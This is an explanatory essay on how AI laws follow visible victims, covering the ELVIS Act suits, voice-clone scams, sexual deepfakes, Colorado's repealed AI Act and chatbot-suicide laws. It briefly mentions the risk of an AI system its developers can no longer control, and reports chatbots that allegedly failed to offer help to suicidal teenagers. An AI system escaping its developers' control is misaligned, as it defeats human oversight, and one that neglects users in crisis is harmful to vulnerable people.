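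None of these three laws is limited to celebrities. Every video customer and every driver got the same rights as Bork and Schaeffer. The famous cases seem instead to have narrowed the laws' subjects to rented films, drivers' records and long lenses. People harmed in other ways had to wait for an amendment, a favorable court ruling or another victim.

### Who has used the ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act also protects every individual, but most of the people it is known to have been used for are famous, and several are dead.

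Johnny Cash's estate brought the first major case under the law on 25 November 2025, against Coca-Cola. The company's advertisement "Go the Distance", which ran during college football games that August, featured a song in a deep voice much like Cash's. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the estate said that an advertising agency had hired a Cash tribute singer specifically to sound as close to the original as possible. The law's sponsors had promoted it as protection against AI, but *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Alleged Unauthorized Vocal Imitation* (Curcio, 2025) notes that the estate did not allege any use of AI.

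The estate also sued under Tennessee's consumer protection law and the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsement, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Coca-Cola admitted that the voice was not Cash's but denied using a "sound-alike singer" (Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*).

In early December 2026, Johnny Cash's estate and Coca-Cola agreed to dismiss their case for good. Callahan (2026), in *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit*, reported that the terms were not public. Despite the headline, there was no verdict. The estate's lawyer had said that the suit would protect the voices of all artists, but a private agreement sets no precedent for other singers to cite in court.

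Elvis Presley's rights holders sued the AI music generator Suno in a California federal court on 6 November 2026, under the ELVIS Act and copyright law. They submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples and asked the court to make Suno destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets (Henderson 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for particular artists' names. The owners of Eminem's music rights sued separately, and both groups want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages (Law360, *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*). They are presumably seeking these damages under copyright law, which, unlike the ELVIS Act, allows fixed awards (up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement).

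Less famous musicians are trying to use publicity rights too. On 31 August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell, who lives in Tennessee, and three other musicians sued Suno in Massachusetts under the publicity laws of Tennessee and many other states. One of the four, Eduardo Calle, has played saxophone on more than 1,700 albums, though few listeners would know his name. According to the musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), typing only "Ed Calle" into Suno produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone under palm trees.

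The plaintiffs in Jason Isbell's lawsuit against Suno made no copyright claims (Bland, 2026, *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians’ Identities*). This could help session players, who often don't own the recordings they play on. If the suit succeeded, it would extend protection from stars to working musicians, but probably no further, because entering the name of someone who has never released a record wouldn't produce music that evokes them. No court had yet decided whether publicity laws apply to AI training and the resulting music, according to Mehta's *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities*.

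Other Tennessee plaintiffs have sued under different laws. A group of independent artists sued Suno under copyright law and Tennessee's consumer protection act, then told the court that citing the consumer act had been a mistake, and the judge dismissed that claim (Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026)).

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that a man used an app running on its Grok model to turn their photographs into sexual images and videos (Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser list claims under California law, a federal trafficking law and Masha's Law, but none under the ELVIS Act. The act's rule on tools would be a poor fit because Grok will edit a picture of anybody.

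Masha's Law was more useful to three girls in Tennessee than their own state's law, which is named after Elvis. Masha's Law is named after Masha Allen, a Russian-born girl who was not a celebrity. Her American adoptive father abused her and put the pictures online. The law gives victims of child sexual exploitation at least $150,000 without requiring them to prove a loss.

No suit by a private person under the ELVIS Act has made the news, and neither has any ruling on what its new provisions mean, though a small case in a county court could easily go unnoticed. Private plaintiffs would have a harder time than celebrities proving their case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the act doesn't specify how a court should decide whether a voice is "readily identifiable". Jurors can recognise Johnny Cash's voice themselves, but to identify a warehouse worker's voice they would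 need witnesses and perhaps an expert, whom the worker would have to pay.

### A mother and a cloned voice

Suppose a scammer clones the voice of Maya, a student, from a video she posted, and uses it to call her mother, Ruth, who lives in Chattanooga. Crying and pretending to be Maya, the caller says she has hit somebody with her car and needs $9,000 for bail. A man who says he is Maya's lawyer explains how to wire the money, and Ruth pays.

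| Who could sue | Whom | Under what | Possible award | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The caller | Ordinary fraud law | $9,000, perhaps punitive damages | Nobody knows who he is |
| Ruth | The caller | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | $500 to $1,500 a call | Nobody knows who he is |
| Maya | The caller | ELVIS Act | His profit from using her voice | A call to one person is probably not "the public" |
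| Maya | Maker of the cloning tool | ELVIS Act | Her provable loss, probably nothing | The tool can copy anyone |
| Maya | The caller | NO FAKES bill, if it passed | $5,000 | Same as under the ELVIS Act, and he is still unknown |
| Ruth | Her bank | Federal rules on electronic payments | Usually nothing | She authorised the payment herself |

The right over a voice belongs to the person whose voice it is, so Maya has the claim under the ELVIS Act even though Ruth lost the money. Maya could argue that a fake plea for bail is fundraising, which the act covers without requiring a public audience, but that stretches the meaning of "fundraising" considerably.

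Ruth's fraud claim is legally strong and would have been just as strong in 1950. She could file it herself for a modest fee in Tennessee's general sessions courts, which hear claims of up to $25,000. But she can't serve papers on someone she can't identify. Hiring a lawyer to trace the call and the payment could cost more than she lost, and the trace may well end abroad.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how often this happens. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, but those totals include investment fraud and other schemes as well as scams that clone a relative's voice. They also depend on victims realising that AI was involved, which Ruth might never do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, with or without AI.

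In June 2023, Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what sounded like her fifteen-year-old daughter sobbing. A man claiming to have kidnapped the girl demanded $1 million, then $50,000, before DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe. Nobody has proved that the voice was a clone. DeStefano was a sympathetic, ordinary victim with a frightening story, but no federal statute on voice-clone fraud followed.

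Most of the applicable law is older. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison. The Federal Communications Commission's 2024 ruling on AI voices gives Ruth her $500. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its rule against impersonating businesses and government to cover the impersonation of individuals, as well as companies that supply the means when they have reason to know of the fraud. It does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Members of Congress have introduced bills to raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI, such as the AI Fraud Deterrence Act of November 2025, but none seems to have become law. Some states have gone further. In 2025 Pennsylvania made it a felony to forge a digital likeness in order to defraud.

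Longer prison sentences do little for Ruth while the police can't find the caller. In Britain, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic bank-transfer fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Victims don't have to know who the fraudster was or whether the voice was real. The rule goes back to a formal complaint by the consumer group Which? in 2016, not to a celebrity case. Ruth's case also shows the rule's limit, since payments sent abroad don't qualify.

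### Fake nudes after the new law

Victims of sexual deepfakes have more legal protection than Ruth does. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act reduced the trade in such images. They counted posts on three websites between November 2024 and September 2025: the anonymous forum 4chan and two sites they left unnamed to avoid advertising them. They compared posts from before and after 28 April 2025, when the House passed the act. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, closed a week later, so the study measures the combined effect of the two events.

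They forecast the count for each category of deepfakes from other pornographic categories on the same site, weighted so that the mixture had closely followed the deepfake category before April. The estimated effect is the gap between the forecast and the actual count afterwards. They then ran the same test on the other categories, as if the law had targeted them, to see how often a gap that striking turns up by chance.

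| Category | Average weekly gap from the forecast | Rank among the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 111 more newly active contributors | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more posts | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 11 more newly active contributors | 1st of 56 |
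| Website B, fakes | 17 more posts | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer posts | 8th of 48 |

Only the celebrity category fell, and that drop could easily be chance. Users may also have stopped applying the label. Website A's deepfake section, which accepts only adults who meet some test of notoriety, grew, so famous women were not safer either.

The targets on 4chan were mostly private individuals. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads from the site's requests board and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of someone. Posters often described the woman as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

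The study shows that the prospect of prison alone did not deter people posting on these sites, and it found no sign that the sites were taking images down. But the results don't show that the act failed. Most importantly, the data end in September 2025, and platforms had no duty to remove images until May 2026. The rise on Website A also started in March, before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days just before the vote. Some of the extra posts must have come from users who had lost MrDeepfakes.

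MrDeepfakes closed because a service provider cut it off, not because of a court order, and few laws apply to such companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) divides the technology behind sexual deepfakes into eleven categories, from training data and image generators to search engines, app stores, hosting companies and payment processors, and examines which of these 63 state laws from 44 states cover. Nearly all the laws target the individual who makes, shares or requests an image. Only five, or 7.9%, explicitly target technology companies or tools.

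California and New York have laws covering the sites where people post the images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the makers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, and Tennessee and Texas also have laws covering the tools. In May 2026, Minnesota banned services that "nudify" pictures. These laws don't cover search engines, app stores or payment companies, although the money passes through them. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 nudifying websites, and a report that found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's.

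Most victims, famous or not, would ask for a law against the person who posted the image. Such a law helps a victim who has found the image and, if she wants a prosecution, has some idea who made it. The women pictured on the 4chan board may never learn that their pictures are there. A rule that shut down the tools, for instance by restricting payment processors, would protect them anyway, but no single victim's story leads naturally to such a rule.

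### Rights open to everyone

Defenders of these laws can fairly say that a celebrity's case often leads to a right for everybody, and stalking is the strongest example. The murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, along with the killings of several women in Orange County by men they had reported, led California to pass the country's first stalking law in 1990. Nearly every other state had one within a few years. Most people who have used those laws are private individuals stalked by a former partner or an acquaintance.

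Whether ordinary people can use a right seems to depend more on what it costs them to enforce it than on how famous the first victim was. A stalking victim can go to the police for free. The Video Privacy Protection Act sets minimum damages of $2,500 and lets winning customers recover their legal fees, so lawyers will represent thousands of them in one case. Even then, the customers may receive little of the money. Netflix settled one such case for $9 million in 2012, and almost all of it went to privacy organisations and the lawyers.

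By this standard, the TAKE IT DOWN Act serves private people well, since asking a platform to remove an image costs nothing. The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills would offer victims fixed sums that might interest a lawyer. The ELVIS Act is the weakest for people whose voices have no commercial value. Tennessee could change that by adding a minimum award, as Congress did in the law prompted by the publication of Bork's video rentals, though Ruth would still need to find the man who called her.

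## AI harms whose victims are scattered, anonymous or unaware

Ruth, the Chattanooga mother who wired $9,000 to a scammer using a cloned voice, knows she was robbed. Many people harmed by AI don't know they were harmed, or have reason to keep quiet, so they never reach a reporter or legislator who might turn their case into a bill.

Some losses are too small for individual victims to fight over. Landlords in many American cities use software, most famously RealPage's, that recommends rents based on data from competing landlords. White House economists estimated in December 2024 that it cost renters $3.8 billion a year in total, but the average loss per affected flat was $70 a month, less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

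Other victims can't tell that AI was involved. Fortune (2024) describes an Amazon hiring tool, trained on old résumés mostly from men, that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon scrapped the tool and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates, but women the company turned down at the time had no way to check.

A third group of victims stays silent out of shame or fear. In February 2025, Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, received an AI-made nude image of himself from a blackmailer who demanded $3,000. His parents learned of the threat only after he killed himself. Victims who survive such threats may never tell anyone.

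Discrimination by software that screens job applicants, tenants or patients mostly goes unnoticed, as it would have at Amazon. Fortune also mentions a system for assessing medical needs that passed over Black patients for special care. No single patient could have noticed this, because seeing the pattern requires comparing many patients' records.

### Colorado passes a law without a victim

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, a flat or medical care. The Colorado AI Act required developers, and companies using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, to assess the risks and to tell people when AI was involved. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 for each violation.

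Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor in the state House, told Connecticut Public (2024) that an algorithm could decide whether people get insurance and "whether you get fired or hired". She was describing a danger to everybody, not harm to a particular constituent.

The bill still moved quickly. According to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legislators introduced it on 10 April and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, 37 days later. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took about twice as long, even with a famous name, a large industry and the governor behind it. A legislature doesn't need a visible victim to pass an AI law. The Colorado bill's Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had a text he had worked out with colleagues in Connecticut, and Kingdon thought having a prepared proposal was important.

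The only famous victim mentioned in the reported debate was Taylor Swift, whom an opponent of the bill brought up. At the Senate hearing on 24 April, the software founder Michael Boucher argued that the state should regulate harms rather than tools. He said Swift would probably be just as upset by a fake made with ordinary photo-editing software (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a group funded by technology companies, described experiencing discrimination as a Black American. Marshall then argued that nobody can always determine what caused a biased result, and that the state should strengthen its civil rights laws instead.

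### Who testified and who lobbied

Colorado publishes the names and affiliations of witnesses at its committee hearings. The witness counts in the table come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), which covers the House hearing on the original bill, and from its summaries of the three attempts to rewrite the act: *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) and *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026).

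| Hearing | Witnesses | In favour | Wanted changes | Against | Neutral | Spoke for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2024, original act | 17 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 May 2025, first rewrite | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 August 2025, second rewrite | 45 | 26 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 May 2026, replacement | 23 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only one of the 17 witnesses at the 2024 House hearing supported the bill as it stood, and she represented an advisory firm. Neither of the two witnesses who spoke for themselves supported it. Two union witnesses opposed it, probably because they thought it was too weak, since both supported the rewrite in August 2025.

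Some of the eight private individuals who testified in August 2025 may have described injuries that the official summaries wouldn't show. But people who testify for themselves aren't necessarily victims. One of the eight, Kara Williams, shares a name with a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that campaigned for the act.

One suitable victim was a Deaf Indigenous woman whom the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups identified only as D.K. when they filed a complaint for her in March 2025. She had done well in seasonal jobs at the software company Intuit, and her supervisor encouraged her to apply for promotion. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), she had to record a video interview on a platform that transcribes speech automatically, without the accommodation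 she asked for. Intuit rejected her, and the feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

HireVue, which makes the platform, called the complaint baseless and said Intuit had not used the platform's AI assessment. So an applicant may be unable to prove what the software did even if she knows which software the employer used. The ACLU's Colorado branch helped to file the complaint and testified on the August rewrite. Its witness may have mentioned D.K., but she never became the public face of the act, as Elliston Berry did for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

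The act's opponents were much better organised than its defenders. According to an Axios count cited in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, more than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists for the special session of August 2025. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, named Google, Amazon, the hiring-software company Workday, and the Colorado and US chambers of commerce as the main opponents of its compromise. The federation had a coalition of about 50 organisations defending the act, but they had fewer lobbyists and no single story to tell.

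### Two years of delay and repeal

Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act, and a month later he, the attorney general and the sponsors publicly promised to change it. In a letter that December, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), a coalition asked legislators to keep and strengthen the act because companies often make such decisions about Coloradans "without their knowledge". The first attempt to rewrite the act failed in May 2025, when Rodriguez himself moved to kill it after a hearing where nobody spoke in its favour.

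Polis added the act to a special session in August 2025, five months before it was due to take effect. An apparent deal on Sunday night fell apart by Monday over how much liability AI developers should share with the companies that use their products. Rodriguez gave up and replaced his whole bill with a new start date, 30 June 2026. The House approved the delay by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3, with nearly all the opposition coming from Democrats who wanted the act to start on time, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Simon thought the episode proved the law "remarkably difficult to undo".

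The legislature undid most of the act less than nine months later. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, the Justice Department joined the suit, and Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. A task force appointed by Polis had already drafted a replacement in meetings that were only partly public. Legislators introduced it on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) reports that Rodriguez sponsored the replacement but told a committee that the first law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent.

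Colorado's replacement act drops the duty to avoid discrimination, the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies must still tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. People who get a bad result can ask for corrections to their data and, in some cases, a human review, but they cannot sue under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. That was still the date on 20 November 2026, and the original act had never taken effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

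At the signing of Colorado's new AI regulation bill, James Coleman, the Senate president and a sponsor, said an employer had ignored his application under the name Rashad, then hired him for the same job when he applied as James (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). The story doesn't involve AI. Coleman could tell it because he had applied under two names and could compare the results, which an applicant who faces ranking software rarely gets to do.

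The deepfake laws fared differently once legislators had passed them.

| Law | Signed | In force | Best-known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | March 2024 | July 2024 | Drake and The Weeknd |
| Colorado's law on deepfakes of candidates | May 2024 | July 2024 | Politicians in general |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | At once for individuals, May 2026 for platforms | Elliston Berry |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Never | None |

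The missing victim may explain part of this. Lawmakers in Denver never had to face the embarrassment of weakening a law in front of a schoolgirl it protected. But the AI Act also covered banks, hospitals, insurers, schools and ordinary employers, so it drew many more opponents than a law on fake nudes. The governor never liked it, and the federal government joined a lawsuit against it. Any of these might have defeated it even if D.K. had attended every hearing.

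### The harms that Congress offered to spare

Colorado's act also became an argument against state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Polis publicly supported the idea, although it would have blocked a law he had signed. Forty attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it, according to EPIC.

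Marsha Blackburn objected in the Senate, partly to protect the ELVIS Act. On 29 June she and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the bar to five years. It exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, publicity rights, a person's name, image, voice and likeness, and unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying technology companies could still exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

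The exemptions fit fairly well with the idea that visible victims get protection. Singers had testified in Congress about cloned voices, and bereaved parents had lobbied for years about social media, while rejected job applicants and tenants got no exemption. The fit is imperfect because the exemptions also covered laws against deceptive practices, which mostly protect anonymous customers, and politicians got no exemption of their own for election deepfakes.

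A simpler explanation is that Blackburn wrote the list. She represents Nashville and had led the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill to make platforms protect minors. Later proposals help distinguish the two explanations because different people drafted them.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to recommend a federal law overriding them. In the order he criticised Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination by name. He told officials to leave state child-safety laws alone, but without Blackburn negotiating, singers lost the exemption for publicity rights. The other exemptions he named, for data centres and for states' own use of AI, did not concern victims.

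According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a package in June 2026 that offered KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age checks in return for blocking state AI laws. The package protected largely the same groups as the 2025 compromise, but offered children and performers federal laws instead of exemptions. People harmed by biased software would have lost state protection and gained nothing from those three measures.

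Two congressional drafts proposed overriding state laws on different terms. One, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have done so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September, Senate negotiators proposed an override that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care could in principle protect people who never learn what harmed them, if the law defines harm widely enough to include discrimination. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were passing more AI laws despite the president's warning.

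### Chatbots and teenage suicide

Legislators passed laws on chatbots without a victim who was already famous. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. He was unknown to the public until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and spoke to the press.

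Three months later Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 243. He cited Setzer's death in promoting it, and Garcia came to Sacramento to support it. Her son's case probably triggered the bill. New York's legislature added a similar but narrower requirement to its budget that May.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. By the time of the lawsuit, California's SB 243 had passed the state Senate and was in its final weeks in the Assembly, so Raine's case could at most have sped up its passage. The legislature approved the bill by 11 September.

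On 16 September Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, along with a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. California's legislators had already passed the bill, but the hearing may have influenced Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it on 13 October.

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep sexual images away from them. Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support because late amendments had weakened the bill. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243.

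#### A mother against the bill

In Colorado, the victim's family then opposed the bill. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, had died by suicide in November 2023, before Setzer's death. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, had thought Juliana was texting friends, but afterwards found her conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Montoya says Juliana mentioned more than 50 times in them that she wanted to die and was never offered help.

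House Bill 26-1263 required chatbot operators to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content and emotional dependence, and to refer suicidal users to help. Montoya testified against it on 26 March 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026). She thought "reasonable measures" would let companies set their own standards. "No bill is better than this bill," she told the committee, which approved the bill 10 to 3. Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids* also reported that a sponsor had hinted Polis might veto anything stronger.

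Her daughter's case still changed the bill's text. Kyle Mullica, the Thornton senator who represents Montoya, invoked Juliana's death when he proposed making chatbots end any conversation that turned sexually explicit. The Miami Herald reported that his amendment passed and that the Senate approved the bill 24 to 11. Polis signed it on 29 May, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to CBS News' *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children*, operators must take "technically feasible" measures against explicit content, which sounds weaker than what Mullica proposed.

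Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) called the Colorado law the strongest child-safety law of its kind in the country, while Montoya said it protected the technology companies. In both California and Colorado, ordinary victims got an issue onto the agenda and a law passed, but bargaining over the law's strength continued whether or not the families approved.

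These victims had some advantages over D.K. They were children whose parents could speak for them without fear of losing a job. ChatGPT and Character.AI were already famous, as X and Grok were in the bikini scandal, so the press had a ready audience. Most importantly, the chatbots had left transcripts, whereas software that ranks job applicants leaves no such record on the applicant's phone. Juliana's death looked at first like one of the harms that nobody connects with AI, but her mother could make the connection because she had the messages.

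### Substitutes for a visible victim

Lawyers can combine many small or hidden injuries in a class action. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent in 2022 after she lost a flat because of its score. The company settled for more than $2 million in 2024 and agreed that for five years it would not score tenants with housing vouchers. Derek Mobley, who says Workday's software helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs, won permission in May 2025 to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his lawsuit. Such suits give legislators a named person to invite as a witness, but neither Louis nor Mobley is on the witness lists for Colorado's rewrites of its AI law, and no AI statute is known to have begun with either case.

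Regulators can look for harm without waiting for a complaint. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots. But that order came almost a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and Congress passed no law on facial recognition in shops after the Rite Aid case.

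Incident databases have the weakest record of prompting laws. The AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's accident report collections, relies mostly on press coverage, so it includes Berry's case but can't include a woman who never learned that software marked her down. Researchers use it to find patterns, but no AI law is known to have started from one of its entries.

At least one audit has helped pass a law against such harms. In August 2019 the ACLU ran photographs of California's 120 state legislators through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them with police mugshots. One was Phil Ting, whose bill to keep the technology out of police body cameras was before the legislature. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting. Newsom signed the bill that October, though the ban lasted only three years. Ting had introduced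 it months before the audit, which sped up its passage. The audit worked partly because legislators were among the victims, which is also why they readily took election deepfakes seriously.

Legislators can also require the audits. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the other 373 may have broken it or may have concluded that it didn't apply.

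The best example of a substitute for a famous victim leading to a law is ProPublica's investigation of RealPage's rent software, published in October 2022. Within days, renters filed the first of many class actions. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, and San Francisco banned such software that year. In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban it. RealPage denied wrongdoing throughout. No famous tenant was involved, and few people could name an ordinary one. The reporters supplied evidence that individual renters couldn't see, and organised tenants' groups were ready to use it. But the first state ban came three years after the investigation, whereas California's chatbot law came one year after Garcia's lawsuit.

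Colorado's replacement law could make more victims visible. From January 2027, if software materially influenced a company's decision to refuse somebody a job, a loan or a flat, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. An applicant in D.K.'s position would at least have a letter to show a reporter. Reed Smith (2026) reported that critics of the bill also wanted people to be able to sue, because the attorney general's office has limited resources. That office has told businesses it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year before the rules apply, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

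## AI harms that have not happened yet

Reporters and auditors can sometimes find people who don't know that software has harmed them, but a future disaster has no victims to find yet. Some people who work on AI safety argue that legislatures' habit of acting after a visible victim appears is a serious flaw, because some AI harms could be enormous or irreversible the first time they happen, and the law would come too late.

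Some people worry about harms such as an epidemic that somebody engineers with a model's help, an attack on a power grid, or a system that its developers can no longer control. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that with threats to human survival, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". AI companies give similar warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

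The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt powerful technologies slowly, which leaves time to notice accidents and correct them.

Legislatures sometimes regulate AI without a victim to prompt them, as they did with Colorado's AI Act and the 2019 laws on election deepfakes. Without a victim, though, they may act more slowly, pass weaker laws or abandon them more easily.

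### Known and statistical lives

Thomas Schelling's essay on what it is worth to save a life, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), contrasts a six-year-old girl, whose life is a known one, with the patients who will die because hospitals get slightly worse. Those patients are statistical lives. They are just as real, but nobody can say in advance who they are. Experiments on the identifiable victim effect suggest that donors may not treat the two kinds of lives very differently. Legislatures might treat them differently, since a known person can appear at a hearing.

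Schelling proposed asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk they face. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so about ten will die, and each would pay $1,000 to remove the danger. Together they would pay $100 million, or $10 million for each life saved. US agencies use values of roughly this size to decide whether a road safety or air pollution rule is worth its cost. So governments routinely protect statistical lives, at least where a legislature has already told an agency to do it.

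The same arithmetic works for a disaster that has never happened. If there is a 1% chance that an AI system will help to kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. A law that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth $1 billion. But if the true chance is 0.01%, the same law is worth only $10 million. Road safety officials can estimate risk from last year's crashes, but no one has a reliable way to tell which of these probabilities is right.

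Future victims who are alive now can speak for themselves, as Natalie Grant did in Nashville, but people not yet born cannot testify or vote. They can rarely sue in the United States, because federal courts require an injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people and a climate scientist acting for future generations sued over climate policy, and a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2020. In 1993, however, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of future generations. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, with mostly advisory powers.

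A legislator who protects people who have not been born yet gets no votes from them, while the companies that must comply with the law can already spend money on campaigns. This is an extreme case of what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Passing such a law requires an advocate who can make up for the absence of current victims.

### Genes and laboratories

Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008 to prevent a harm that had mostly not happened yet. The act bars health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic test results against them. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, first introduced a version in 1995, when few people had taken such a test.

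There were a few real victims. A laboratory in Berkeley, California, had tested Black employees for the sickle cell trait without telling them, and the railway company BNSF had secretly run genetic tests on workers who reported wrist injuries. BNSF settled the case for $2.2 million in 2002. But none of these workers became famous, and supporters mostly talked about fear. In one government study, almost a third of the people offered a test for inherited breast cancer risk turned it down, citing worries about discrimination. Fear of future discrimination was already causing measurable harm, because patients were avoiding useful tests and scientists were losing volunteers.

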